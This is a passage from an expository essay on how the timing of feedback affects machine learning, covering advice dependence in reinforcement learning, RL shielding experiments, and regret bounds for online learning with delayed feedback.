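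Language models can become dependent on advice in their prompts. In *AutoScaffold*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on simulated household tasks and tested it without advice. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to 86.7% success, but adding a fixed set of written advice during training reduced this to 78.6%. When a stronger model kept revising the advice and gave it in at most half of the training attempts, success rose to 93.9%. Giving the revised advice in every attempt also led to worse results than ordinary training.

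One reason is specific to methods such as GRPO, which learn nothing from a task when all the attempts at it earn the same score. With G attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

The chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 34% when the probability of success, p, is 0.05. It rises to 99% when p is 0.5 but falls back to 34% when p is 0.95. Advice that makes a hard task too easy is therefore no more useful for training than no advice. Another reason, suggested by Russin and colleagues' work, is that a network that succeeds by using information in its input makes few errors, so its weights change little.

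Dependence on written advice is avoidable. *SKILL0* (2026) gradually removed a model's written advice during training, and the model did about as well without it (87.9%) as with it (86.3%).

Protection from mistakes can have a similar effect. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a program called a shield blocked an agent's dangerous moves in a snake game. With the shield off, an agent that had trained without it outperformed all those that had trained with it, including those that had lost 100 points for every blocked move. The paper suggests that these penalized agents learned less about safety because the penalty was for moves that might lead to a crash, not for crashing. A supervisor who always steps in early could cause the same problem if she only prevents mistakes. Zhu and colleagues' supervisors also demonstrated the right actions, which may be why early takeovers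 worked better in their study.

In all these experiments, the agent had help while it was acting. An agent can't rely on a mark or explanation during an attempt if it arrives afterward and only the training program uses it. The risk of dependence is therefore a reason to withhold hints and rescues some of the time, but not to delay feedback on finished work.

### What a delay costs in theory

A branch of mathematics called online learning studies delay without any assumptions about human memory. In each round, a learner picks an action and earns a reward. Its regret is the total reward it would have earned from the best single action, minus what it actually earned:

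Rₙ = max Σ rₜ(a) − Σ rₜ(aₜ)

Here n is the number of rounds, aₜ is the action the learner picked in round t, rₜ gives the rewards in that round, and the maximum is over all fixed actions a. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) derived bounds on regret when feedback arrives τ rounds late.

If each round is an independent draw from the same source, the delay adds a fixed cost:

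regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ · Gᵢ

Δᵢ is how much worse action i is, on average, than the best action. Gᵢ is the largest number of ratings for action i outstanding at once, which can't exceed τ. An old rating is as informative as a new one, so delay does harm only through the actions the learner takes while waiting.

An adversary may instead choose the rewards in each round, so that old ratings can mislead. The learner can then run τ + 1 copies of its program in rotation, and each copy has its last rating by the time its next turn comes. But each copy learns from only a fraction of the rounds. If regret without delay is at most f(n), the limit becomes

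regret with delay ≤ (τ + 1) · f(n / (τ + 1))

Suppose a chatbot chooses between two styles of answer, and every rating arrives 99 rounds late. Without the delay, its regret would be at most √n. In the independent case, if users approve of one style 60% of the time and the other 50%, Δ is 0.1 for the worse style, so the delay adds at most 0.1 × 99 ≈ 10 to the regret. Against an adversary, regret with the delay is at most 100 · √(n/100) = 10√n.

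| Rounds | No delay | Delay, independent rounds | Delay, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 110 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 10,000 |

*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) refines these limits. It reports that the best possible regret against an adversary is about √(Kn) + √D, where K is the number of actions and D is the sum of all the delays. The delay now adds a separate term instead of multiplying the whole regret, but that term still grows with the number of rounds. The paper's algorithm comes close to the best possible regret whether rewards are drawn from fixed distributions or set by an adversary, and using it does not require knowing in advance which applies. The analysis assumes that the adversary fixes all the rewards beforehand, so it does not cover people like MacGlashan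 and colleagues' raters, whose standards changed with the dog's behaviour.

The theory also leaves out much of what makes timing matter in practice. It assumes that every rating carries a timestamp identifying its round, so credit assignment is not a problem, and that the content of the feedback is fixed when the learner acts, so waiting can't improve it. Suppose that, as in the simulated shop, immediate ratings favour the worse style and later ones favour the better style. A chatbot that learned from the immediate ratings could lose 0.1 in every round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. Waiting for the later ratings would add at most about 10 to the loss.

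That judgment can reverse if the system causes harm while waiting for feedback. One of Joulani and colleagues' algorithms repeats an action until a rating for it arrives, which in this example could mean 100 times. That is tolerable for a style of answer, but not for spilling hot coffee. Regret adds up losses without treating irreversible ones differently.

### Which reasons survive

The explanations that depend on human memory and attention mostly don't apply to machines, because a developer can store a correction and replay it. Later training can overwrite what a model learned from earlier corrections, which is a reason to repeat those corrections rather than delay new ones. The benefit people get from letting a mistake fade before it is corrected has no counterpart in a model's weights, and a model can give late feedback full attention if there is a record of the behavior being corrected.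 The explanation that learners come to depend on feedback still applies, but only to help that the agent can use while it acts.

Explanations that concern the teacher and her signal apply to machines much better, because replaying a correction can't add information that was missing when she gave it. A customer who rates advice before knowing whether it was good gives an equally uninformed rating to a human adviser and a chatbot. The learner also has to guess what the teacher meant when a recast comes after the conversation, or when a "bad" comes after the robot has turned away. A timestamp can help a machine guess, but only if that person's reaction time is known or the signal identifies the action it refers to.
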